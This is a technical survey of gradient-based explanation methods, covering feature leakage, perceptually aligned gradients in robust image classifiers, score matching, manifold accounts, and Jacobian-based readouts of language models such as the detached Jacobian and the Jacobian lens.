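A simplified dataset allows a proof. In its simplest form an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining nine are zero. Up to a constant factor, the network in the theorem is

f(x) = ReLU(1 + s) − ReLU(1 − s), with s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Between s = −1 and s = 1 this equals 2s, so the gradient has five equal entries followed by five zeros, wherever the signal is. (At the data points themselves one unit sits exactly at its threshold. Either choice for its slope still gives five equal entries.)

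The proof treats an infinitely wide network as a weighted average of hidden units, each with a fixed total weight size. According to an earlier theorem, if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning the largest worst-case score for the correct class. It remains to find one:

1. Give equal weight to all ten data points (five positions, two classes) and ask which single hidden unit scores best on average.
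2. If its five input weights are unequal, replace the largest and the smallest with their mean. The score does not fall and the weights get smaller, which leaves room to enlarge something else. The best unit therefore has five equal weights.
3. Combine two such units, one for each class. Every data point then has the same margin, and this is enough to make the pair optimal.

In the ten-number case, the pair has a margin of 0.20. Ten separate detectors, each active only for its own position and class, would have a gradient that marks only the signal, but their margin would be at most 0.05 under the same limit on weight size. Sharing one unit across positions allows the larger margin but causes feature leakage.

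The theorem assumes infinite width, convergence and very little noise. It also shows only that one largest-margin classifier behaves this way, and others may not. But in an experiment that supports the theorem, an ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units gave equal weight to all five positions, while an adversarially trained one singled out the position with the signal. Shah and colleagues prove the corresponding result for adversarial training only by assuming a conjecture.

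Leakage alone does not explain the negative DiffROAR scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. In the ten-number example, the top 50% of coordinates are the five possible signal positions, which allow perfect accuracy. The bottom 50% are always zero and allow only guessing. The gradient would therefore score +50 points even though it fails to locate the signal among the five. The negative scores need some further cause, such as leaking masks or clustered pixels.

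### Tests from 2026 and vision transformers

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem for gradient-based methods. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to BlockMNIST and again found substantial leakage in an accurate network.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the brightness scale in their watermark experiments, where explanation methods had highlighted the watermark regardless of its role in training. With 1 as the darkest value and 0 as the brightest, the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But for networks trained on watermarked images, Integrated Gradients now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. An explanation that depends on how the file encodes brightness is a poor guide to evidence. This fault comes from multiplying by pixel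 values. The plain gradient does not share it, because reversing the brightness scale for a fixed function changes only the gradient's sign.

Clark and colleagues note in their account of the EXACT benchmarks that a network may use only part of the evidence planted in an image, so a map that omits part of a planted shape is not necessarily wrong. This weakness of planted-evidence tests does not affect the BlockMNIST result, which concerns importance placed on a block that carries no information.

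The evidence for vision transformers is less direct. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of each map that fell inside the outline of the labelled object in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A random map would have a share of 18%. The plain gradient's share was 44% for ResNet-50 and 30% for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. It was 29% for Swin-B and 28% for MaxViT-S, two transformers with more local forms of attention, and 46% for MobileViT, which mixes convolution with attention. VarGrad did better than the plain gradient on every network, as it had in ROAR, with 58% for ResNet-50 and 40% for ViT-B/16.

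The networks also differed in size, so attention may not explain the gap. An object's outline is also not the same as the class evidence. Snow behind a husky may help a network identify it, while most of the dog's body would fit a wolf equally well. The 13 methods in the comparison do not include an edge detector, which might also beat a random map because objects have more edges than sky or grass. These results show that gradients find objects better than chance, but less well in the standard transformer than in ResNet-50. They do not overturn the finding that an ordinary network's gradient can be large where the image contains no class evidence, and they do not show how often this happens in transformers.

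## Robust training and gradients that follow the data

Adversarial training improved the DiffROAR scores of gradients and kept them off the null block in BlockMNIST. It also changes how gradients look. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss for ordinary and robust networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. The researchers only rescaled the values and clipped the most extreme ones, so image processing does not explain the difference. Adding the same function to every logit does not explain it either, because that function cancels in the gradient of the loss.

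### Generating images with a classifier

Researchers call a gradient perceptually aligned if people recognise features of the class in it. They often judge this indirectly, by changing an image along the gradient over many steps and looking at the result. When Tsipras and colleagues did this with changes much larger than those used in training, the images made with robust networks came to look like members of another class, while those made with ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the original.

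Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same procedure to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of a class, drew a starting image from it, and changed that image step by step to lower a robust ResNet-50's loss for the class. On ImageNet the results had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. The score is higher when a separate network classifies the images confidently and finds many different classes among them. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, the classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score is inflated because their images are essentially adversarial examples,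 which tend to fool other networks too. The Fréchet Inception Distance is the better guide to image quality, and the classifier's score on it indicates that the images are rough.

The procedure can also show what a classifier relies on. For one robust classifier that distinguished horses from zebras, it changed the backgrounds instead of the animals, presumably because the background was enough to tell the classes apart.

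Classifiers can show the effect without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the image and guarantees that small enough perturbations cannot change the prediction. They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. They then moved images by up to 40, or about 0.10 per pixel value. Recognisable features of the target class appeared, but the pictures often lacked coherence. For example, a generated "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Weaker smoothing scattered the features over the image, while stronger smoothing tended to produce a single object.

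Like pullback ascent, this procedure gives only indirect evidence about the Jacobian at the original image. Adversarial training also flattens the decision boundary, which may help successive steps build one object instead of undoing each other. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 survey, warns that claims about human alignment rest mostly on visualisations. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that models with more human-like representations are not always more robust.

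Two practical results provide less subjective evidence. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that steering a diffusion model with gradients from a robust classifier produces better images than using gradients from an ordinary one. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that attackers can generally reconstruct more recognisable training faces from more robust face classifiers.

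### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether the relation also holds in reverse. They trained classifiers on unperturbed images with the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the direction of every class gradient:

λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))]

Here g_c(x) is a target direction for class c at image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest targets point from x towards a representative of class c, which can be one training image, the class mean or the image nearest to x in a limited set from the class. A more principled target comes from the score a diffusion model has learned.

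The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones and about as robust as adversarially trained ones. They did better than adversarially trained networks when data were scarce and when the networks were vision transformers trained from scratch. Adding the penalty to existing adversarial training methods raised robustness by up to 2.24% against the kind of attack used in training and up to 5.25% against other kinds.

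The experiment shows that training for these directions produces robustness, but not that every network with such gradients is robust. Adding the same function to every logit can give an ordinary network picture-like class gradients and leave it as fragile as before. The simple targets also suggest a cause of the robustness that has little to do with human perception. A logit whose gradient points towards a fixed image r everywhere depends only on the distance to r. If every logit were the same decreasing function of distance to its own class average, the network would assign each image to the nearest average, with flat decision boundaries halfway between the averages. Training imposes these directions only at the training images, but it pushes the network towards such a smooth function.

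*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes robust training as imposing a human prior on what a network learns, since people also ignore small changes to pixels. This explains why the gradient becomes less sensitive to such changes, but a shorter gradient can still look like noise. Three more specific hypotheses address the gradient's direction.

### Logits as a density

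Srinivas and Fleuret read the logits as a model of the data. Any softmax classifier defines a joint density of images and classes,

p(x, c) = exp(f_c(x)) / Z

where the constant Z makes the total probability 1. (It exists if pixel values are limited to a fixed range.) Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over the classes gives back the softmax probabilities. Within class c, the density is proportional to exp(f_c(x)), and constant factors disappear from the gradient of a logarithm, so

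∇ log p(x | c) = ∇f_c(x)

The class gradient is therefore the score of an implicit class density. If that density resembles the true one, the gradient points towards images more typical of the class and should look like image structure.

Training for classification does not require the two densities to match. Suppose two equally likely classes each have a single, normally distributed input with variance 1, and their means are 1 and −1. The true scores are 1 − x and −1 − x. The logits x and −x have different gradients, 1 and −1, but they give exactly the right class probabilities because the difference between them equals the difference between the true log densities.

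The true score can also be a poor indicator of the evidence for a class. At x = 3, the score for the first class is −2 because 3 is unusually high for that class, but raising x further makes the class even more probable.

To test the explanation, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, while improving or worsening the match. Score matching minimises the average squared difference between the model's score and the true one. The true score is unknown, but integration by parts turns the objective, up to a constant, into

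E[ tr H(x) + ½‖∇f_c(x)‖² ]

where H is the Hessian of the correct class's logit. The first term rewards a logit that peaks at real images, and the second penalises a steep one. The researchers estimated the trace from the average change in the logit when noise v of variance σ² is added to each pixel:

tr H(x) ≈ (2/σ²) E[f_c(x + v) − f_c(x)]

This takes one extra forward pass and no backward pass. They used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU so that the trace would not be zero. They also penalised large traces, because the objective would otherwise reward an infinitely sharp peak at every training image.

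The table compares four versions of an 18-layer ResNet. The last column shows how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class in images generated by raising that class's logit.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With the trace pushed up instead of down | 74.9% | 16.4% |
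| With a penalty on gradient length only | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Score matching made the gradients look more like the objects and the generated images less noisy, though none of the images were realistic. The opposite training had the reverse effects. Both results are what the hypothesis predicts. Score matching reduced accuracy by 5.8 points, though other settings of the penalty reduced it less.

The last row is a problem for the hypothesis because penalising the gradient's length uses only one of the two terms in the objective, yet it produced better images than score matching, with a drop of only 1.4 points. The ordinary network's implicit density was also poor, giving noisy images a higher density than real ones on average. Density matching is thus a more plausible account of regularised networks than of ordinary ones. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*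 (2022) supports this account for networks trained on noisy images. It analyses how their loss changes with the noise level and derives a term that aligns gradients with the data.

Srinivas and Fleuret also deleted the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the resulting images. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradient did. Srinivas and Fleuret present this as evidence of better explanations. But since the better maps came from other networks, the test may mostly measure how well a gradient map locates the objects.

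### Gradients in the tangent space

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) proposes a weaker condition, that a gradient looks structured to the extent that it lies in the tangent space of the data manifold, because a small step in such a direction leads to another plausible image.

The tangent space of real photographs is unknown, so the researchers built datasets for which they could compute it. For small digits, they trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to a few numbers and uses a decoder to turn such numbers back into an image. They fed random numbers to the decoder and labelled the resulting images with another classifier. All these images lie on the surface that the decoder can reach, and the columns of the decoder's Jacobian span its tangent space. For harder images such as those in CIFAR-10, random numbers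 gave poor pictures, so the researchers passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions.

Their measure is the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space, divided by the length of the whole gradient. For a random direction it is about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the tangent space and d is the number of pixels. The digit images had k = 10 and d = 1,024, so a random direction would score about 0.1. An ordinary network's gradient averaged 0.31, its gradient times the input averaged 0.40, and a robust network's gradient averaged 0.68. Squaring these ratios gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the tangent space. That share was about 10% for the ordinary network's gradient and 46% for the robust one's, so by this count even the robust gradient lay mostly outside the tangent space.

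During ordinary training, the measure started at chance, rose rapidly in the first steps, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. This decline did not occur with adversarial training. Networks trained on random labels also became partly aligned, so some of the alignment is unrelated to the classes.

In a user study, people compared pairs of maps without knowing what the maps were. When two maps of the same digit differed in their tangent fraction (0.38 and 0.32 on average), participants called the one with the higher fraction more structured 315 times and the other 143 times. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, they judged that gradient times input highlighted the object better 217 times and that the gradient did 36 times. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence because multiplying by the input copies the object into the map.

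Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, though it has no connection to the network. On the digit images, the tangent space alone ranked pixels better in the ROAR test than any of the explanation methods did. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the tangent space as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

Bordt and colleagues' own theorem casts doubt on whether a gradient must align with the data's tangent space to show what determines the class. They construct a closed curve of data points that runs along the first coordinate for half its length and at right angles to it for the rest. The class is the sign of the first coordinate. A classifier with the largest possible margin makes no errors, and its gradient always points along the first coordinate. The gradient therefore lies in the tangent space on about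 half of the data and is perpendicular to it on the rest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not guarantee alignment. But at every point, the gradient marks the only coordinate that determines the class, even where it is perpendicular to the data.

### Robustness off the manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect the tangent space to robustness. Split the gradient g of an output f into a part g_on in the tangent space and a part g_off perpendicular to it, and split random noise u in the same way. The output is off-manifold robust to degree ρ₁ if

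E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

so that only a small part of its response to noise comes from directions that leave the manifold. Its gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree ρ₂ if

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ₂

Their first theorem states that for very small Gaussian noise the two properties are the same, with ρ₁ = ρ₂. The proof has three steps:

1. By a first-order Taylor expansion, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u.
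2. If each coordinate of the noise has variance σ², the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖².
3. For the off-manifold noise, g·u_off equals g_off·u, so the average of its square is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing this by the result of step 2 cancels σ² and leaves the second definition.

For example, if the gradient is (3, 1) and the tangent space is horizontal, independent noise of variance σ² in both coordinates produces a mean squared change of 10σ² in the output, and vertical noise alone produces σ². The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.1, which is also the ratio of the gradient's squared vertical component to its squared norm.

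The calculation works for any subspace, even one chosen at random. The theorem therefore restates a claim about gradients as one about noise, but does not explain why training should favour the tangent space of the data. Srinivas and colleagues offer an explanation that they admit is not rigorous. A penalty on ‖g‖² is the sum of a penalty on ‖g_on‖² and one on ‖g_off‖². Separating the classes requires g_on, but g_off has no effect on the loss at the data, so it can shrink without increasing that loss. Walker and colleagues used similar reasoning for the part of a class gradient at right angles to the image.

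If the argument is right, robust training should first remove sensitivity to off-manifold changes and reduce accuracy only when it starts to affect sensitivity to changes along the manifold. To test this, the researchers trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training. They used an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image, then measured how much the classifier's output changed after steps of equal length along that space and perpendicular to it. To measure perceptual alignment, they compared gradients with the score from a diffusion model using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on another network's features that agrees well with human judgements.

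All three training methods produced the same sequence. With little regularisation, which the paper calls weak robustness, networks responded more to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold, and their gradients looked like noise. As regularisation increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant. The gradients were most similar to the score in this intermediate range, which the paper calls Bayes-aligned because the networks resemble an ideal classifier there. With still more regularisation, which the paper calls excessive robustness, the networks also stopped responding to changes along the manifold, accuracy and similarity to the score fell, and the gradients no longer looked like features of the class. A benchmark that rewards robustness without limit could therefore favour networks with less informative gradients.

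The similarity measure provides little evidence about classes, however. For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues compared the sum of all ten logit gradients with the score for all images. This sum is ten times the average class gradient, which has no effect on the softmax output. Using one class's gradient and a class-specific score gave qualitatively the same result, but even a class-specific score can consist mostly of structure that all classes share, as the earlier discussion of denoisers showed. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that robust gradients look like natural images than that they look like a particular class. The first theorem does not link the two sets of measurements either, because the paper defines the network's output as class probabilities but takes the gradients before the softmax.

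A direction in the tangent space is not necessarily meaningful to people. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out that some adversarial examples stay on the data manifold. To avoid these when searching for a realistic image of another class, they measure distances with JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of a robust network's features. They use a robust network because they consider an ordinary network's features too easy to fool.

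### The optimal classifier and the noise-cancelling input

The tangent space also contains changes that have nothing to do with the class, such as a different lawn behind a dog. Srinivas and colleagues therefore define a smaller signal manifold. The signal is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels, called the distractor, have the same distribution in every class. Some tasks have no distractor, for instance when every part of the background is related to the class. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

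Their second theorem states that the gradients of an optimal classifier do lie there, so they are zero on every distractor pixel. The two-sensor example, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, contradicts this. To give the data a smooth density, s has variance 1 around a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The disturbance d has the same distribution in both classes, so x₂ is the distractor and x₁ the signal. The optimal log-odds are 2(x₁ − x₂), and their gradient is (2, −2), which is nonzero on the distractor.

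The proof, in the paper's appendix, starts from a correct identity:

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − Σₖ p(k | x) ∇ log p(x | k)

It then assumes that ∇ log p(x | k) on the distractor pixels is the same for every class k, so that the two terms cancel. In the example, the derivative of log p(x | k) with respect to x₂ is x₁ − x₂ − m − x₂/9, where the class mean m is 1 or −1. This derivative differs by 2 between the two classes, so the terms do not cancel.

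For a fixed choice of pixels, the cancellation requires that the distractor add no information about the class once the signal is known, but the definition requires only that the distractor carry none by itself. Photographs can easily satisfy the definition without meeting the condition for cancellation. For example, the colour of a white wall in a photograph may be unrelated to which fruit lies in front of it, but it shows the colour of the light, which helps to judge whether the fruit is an orange or a lemon.

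Srinivas and colleagues also argue that a linear model trained with weight decay gives zero weight to any input uncorrelated with the label. The same example refutes this. Minimising squared error plus λ‖w‖² makes the weight on x₂ 9/(9 + λ) times the size of the weight on x₁, which is 90% at λ = 1 and 50% at λ = 9. As λ grows, the weights approach the direction (1, 0), the pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense. Regularisation can thus move a gradient towards the inputs that are informative about the class on their own, but it does so by weakening useful noise cancellation. In the original version of the example, where s is always 1 or −1, accuracy falls from 100% without a penalty to 75% at λ = 9.

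Their experiment with a known distractor could not reveal this problem. They placed a fixed letter A above or below an MNIST digit and added noise to one or the other. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This supports the hypothesis for irrelevant objects, but the letter shared no noise with the digit, so a network could not use the letter to cancel noise on the digit.

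### Features that predict the class but look like noise

According to the off-manifold account, the noisy part of an ordinary gradient is a by-product that training failed to remove. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that networks are fragile because they rely on features that predict the class but are not robust. People do not notice these features, so a gradient that follows them would look like noise even though it reflects real evidence about the class.

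Tsipras and colleagues show how this is possible with a model problem. The label is 1 or −1. The first input equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other d inputs is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one of these weak inputs alone predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. Shifting every weak input by 0.06 against the label makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. A linear classifier trained adversarially relies on the first input and is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

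The gradient of the optimal log-odds has an entry of 2.94 for the first input and 0.06 for each weak one. Together, the entries for the weak inputs make up 81% of its squared length. If the weak inputs were pixels and half of them, chosen at random, had means of the opposite sign, this part of the ordinary gradient would look like static, even though every entry would correctly mark a pixel that carries information about the class. The robust gradient would be easier to read because it leaves out most of the evidence about the class.

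Robust networks also lose accuracy in practice. The robust ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, while the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues used for ROAR reached 76.7%. A readable gradient from a robust network does not show what a more accurate ordinary network uses.

The two accounts imply different results when training removes the noisy part of the gradient. Accuracy should hold if that part carries no evidence and fall if it consists of weak features. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues found an intermediate range in which off-manifold sensitivity had dropped and the networks were still accurate, which favours the first account for at least part of the noise. But they estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses 3,072 values to 128 and so discards fine detail. Weak features in that detail would count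 as off-manifold even if they predict the class. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the gradient.

### How large a network's class regions are

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from images of uniform random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network's confidence exceeded 90%. They measured the effective dimension of the samples as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' principal directions.

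For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP gave similar results for images matching "a photo of a bedroom" and images matching a string of random letters. In each case, the samples looked like noise. If a small change can make a network confidently label almost any noise image "cat", the direction of that change contains little information about cats.

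Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robustness increased, but the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. Only a few classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable samples. In a network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, these were deer, dogs and horses, with dimensions of 80, 133 and 140. A network that withstood attacks on 43% produced no recognisable samples, and its classes had dimensions of about 1,400 to 3,000. The samples' principal directions matched those of real photographs barely better than chance. Robust training alone therefore does not guarantee class gradients that lead to recognisable images.

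Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares every image the network assigns to the class with photographs only. People still recognise a dog under a little static, so the set of images they accept as dogs also extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The measured dimension also depends on the starting points. Uniform noise has a dimension of 3,072, and if gradient ascent stops after a short step, the resulting samples keep nearly all of those dimensions, whatever the shape of the class region. The measured dimension is best read as how much the gradient has to change a noise image before the network classifies it confidently.

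The starting point may also explain why Santurkar and colleagues got recognisable pictures much more easily. They sampled their starting images from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of the target class, so the images had the class's typical colours and layout before the classifier's gradient changed anything.

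## Jacobians of language models

Following an image classifier's gradient always leads to another image, even if it looks like static, because any list of pixel values is an image. A language model instead splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 numbers. We can differentiate the model's output with respect to these numbers, but a slightly altered embedding matches no token, so no sentence produces it.

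### What lies between two tokens

Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and a logit equals 3z − z², where z is the embedding. At the first token the slope is 3, so the local linear model predicts that the logit rises by 3 if the second token replaces the first, and by 9 if the third does. The actual changes are 2 and 0. The derivative is correct, but replacing the first token with even the nearest other token changes the embedding too much for the linear model to be accurate.

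In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in an ordinary sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually shifted the weight from one to the other. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the internal activations moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, they stayed close to the activations for one country and then switched sharply to those for the other. In these later layers, a derivative taken at a real country name would miss most of the effect of changing the country. This is the saturation problem again, and smaller steps can't avoid it here because text changes by whole tokens.

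A language model predicts the next token, so each token in its vocabulary is a class with its own class gradient. People can't recognise a class by looking at a direction in embedding space, so researchers translate the direction into words by finding the tokens whose vectors match it best. Whether a gradient seems to resemble its class therefore depends partly on the method of translation.

Gradients can still guide a search through real text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models, uses derivatives to shortlist token replacements and then runs the model to check which ones help. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) uses this method to find prompts that make a given continuation more likely. For the small model SmolLM-360M, the loss on the continuation "British Army was divided" was 11.2 with the original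 prompt and 7.2 with a string of unrelated word fragments found by the search. Similarly, following the gradient of an ordinary image classifier raises the class score without producing a recognisable member of the class.

### Aligned gradients in text classification

Gabrielli and colleagues also adapted the penalty that Ganz and colleagues had used to align the gradients of image classifiers. Because tokens are discrete, they differentiated with respect to h, an internal vector in which DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, summarises a sentence. They kept DistilBERT fixed and trained a classifier on h to sort Amazon reviews into 12 classes, each combining one of four languages with a rating of one, three or five stars. The penalty was lower when each class gradient pointed from h towards the vector of a randomly chosen review from that class. In a second version, the target for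 every class was the input itself.

The classifier with class targets had robustness scores between 25.7% and 49.3% under five attack settings, compared with 8.9% to 36.5% for a classifier without the penalty. Using the input as the target made the gradients resemble the input, but the scores were between 8.0% and 28.3%, lower than without the penalty in every setting. This is probably because a common target pushes all the class gradients in the same direction, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

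The experiment supports the link between gradient direction and robustness in data other than images, but it provides little evidence about whether the gradients capture meaning. The random targets for a class average out to the direction from h to the class mean, so the classifier may have learned only to compare distances to class means, as with the simplest image targets. The attacks make small numerical changes, which do not correspond to rewording a review. The scores measure robustness, not whether the gradients contain recognisable features of a language or a rating.

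Gabrielli and colleagues considered the penalty unsuitable for language models that predict the next token. The gradient for one token lacks the context of the sentence, and a penalty with one term per class would need hundreds of thousands of terms. Instead, they trained a small model to recover its input tokens from the gradients. The resulting gradients identify the input rather than describe the predicted class.

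### A linear map that reproduces one prediction

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention moves information between positions, other parts of each layer transform it within a position, and normalisation rescales it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into one logit per token.

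Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that one can write this computation as an exact linear map for a given prompt. During the backward pass, he held fixed the gates in the activation functions, the attention weights (which determine how much each position takes from the others) and the size by which normalisation divides each vector, much as Satkiewicz and colleagues did for image networks. The forward pass stays the same. Because the linear layers in these models have no biases, the final vector y for a prompt with token embeddings xᵢ is

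y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺(x) xᵢ

with one matrix Jᵢ⁺ per token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. Together they form an effective linear operator.

Golden tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. The reconstruction error was about a millionth of the output's standard deviation with 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth with 16-bit arithmetic. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. Because the algebra guarantees that the reconstruction equals the output, the small error confirms only that the software froze the right terms.

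The singular vectors are more informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The leading left singular vectors often decoded to possible next tokens, such as "most" and "one". The right singular vectors decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it. Golden also decoded each layer's output separately. The early layers gave unintelligible tokens. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens changed from general words for bridges to places around San Francisco and then to "Golden", the token the model predicted.

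Part of this pattern would appear for any function. If a prompt has a single token with embedding x and the output is y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also turns x into y exactly. It has one nonzero singular value, with a right singular vector along x and a left singular vector along y. These vectors would decode to the prompt and the prediction, although the matrix contains nothing about how the model gets from one to the other. Golden's matrices do come from the trained weights, and the San Francisco place names appear in neither the prompt nor the prediction, so they are better evidence of learned associations than the low rank or the reappearance of "bridge" and "most".

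### Exact at one input and wrong beside it

As with the SiLU gate earlier, a detached Jacobian can reproduce an output without correctly predicting how it changes. Suppose a normalisation step divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). Treating the length as a constant gives a detached Jacobian that multiplies everything by 0.2, which reproduces this output exactly. If the input doubles to (6, 8), the true output stays at (0.6, 0.8), but the detached Jacobian predicts (1.2, 1.6).

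The ordinary Jacobian has rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072). Multiplying it by (3, 4) gives zero, so it does not reproduce the output, but it correctly predicts that lengthening the vector leaves the output unchanged. Predicting the effect of a change in the input requires the terms that describe how gates, attention weights and scales respond to it, and the detached Jacobian omits those terms.

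Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian can be extremely different a short distance away, but considers this less important for language models because their inputs are separate points in embedding space. That is a fair reason not to worry about tiny perturbations of embeddings. But replacing "Marin" with another word moves the input to a different point with its own detached Jacobian, so the original Jacobian does not show what the replacement would do.

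In a pilot experiment, Golden used detached Jacobians to steer models. He computed one at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix is exact for the original phrase, but here it was applied to a distant input, and the published results are one example for each of three models. A matrix dominated by one singular value maps most inputs to nearly the same direction, so it could push almost any prompt towards the bridge without describing how the model processes that prompt.

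### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues gave up exactness at one prompt and averaged ordinary Jacobians over many. For layer ℓ, their Jacobian lens uses the matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over both positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. It yields one matrix per layer, which stays the same for every prompt. To read an activation h, one computes

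softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Here norm is the model's final normalisation. The logit lens, an older method, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that intermediate layers already use the same coordinates as the last one.

If we ignore the final normalisation, each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's class gradient with respect to the activation, averaged over contexts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a very small step raises the token's average score fastest when taken in the direction of this vector.

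The researchers averaged Jacobians over prompts because the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. In a riddle about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the concept "spider" should raise the score of "8". In a story about a spider in the bath, it might raise the score of "drain". In both contexts, it would probably also increase the model's tendency to say "spider" at some point. Averaging should preserve this shared effect and cancel the rest.

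### Reading a concept and changing it

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The lens readout at intermediate layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used this concept, the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and the answer changed to "6".

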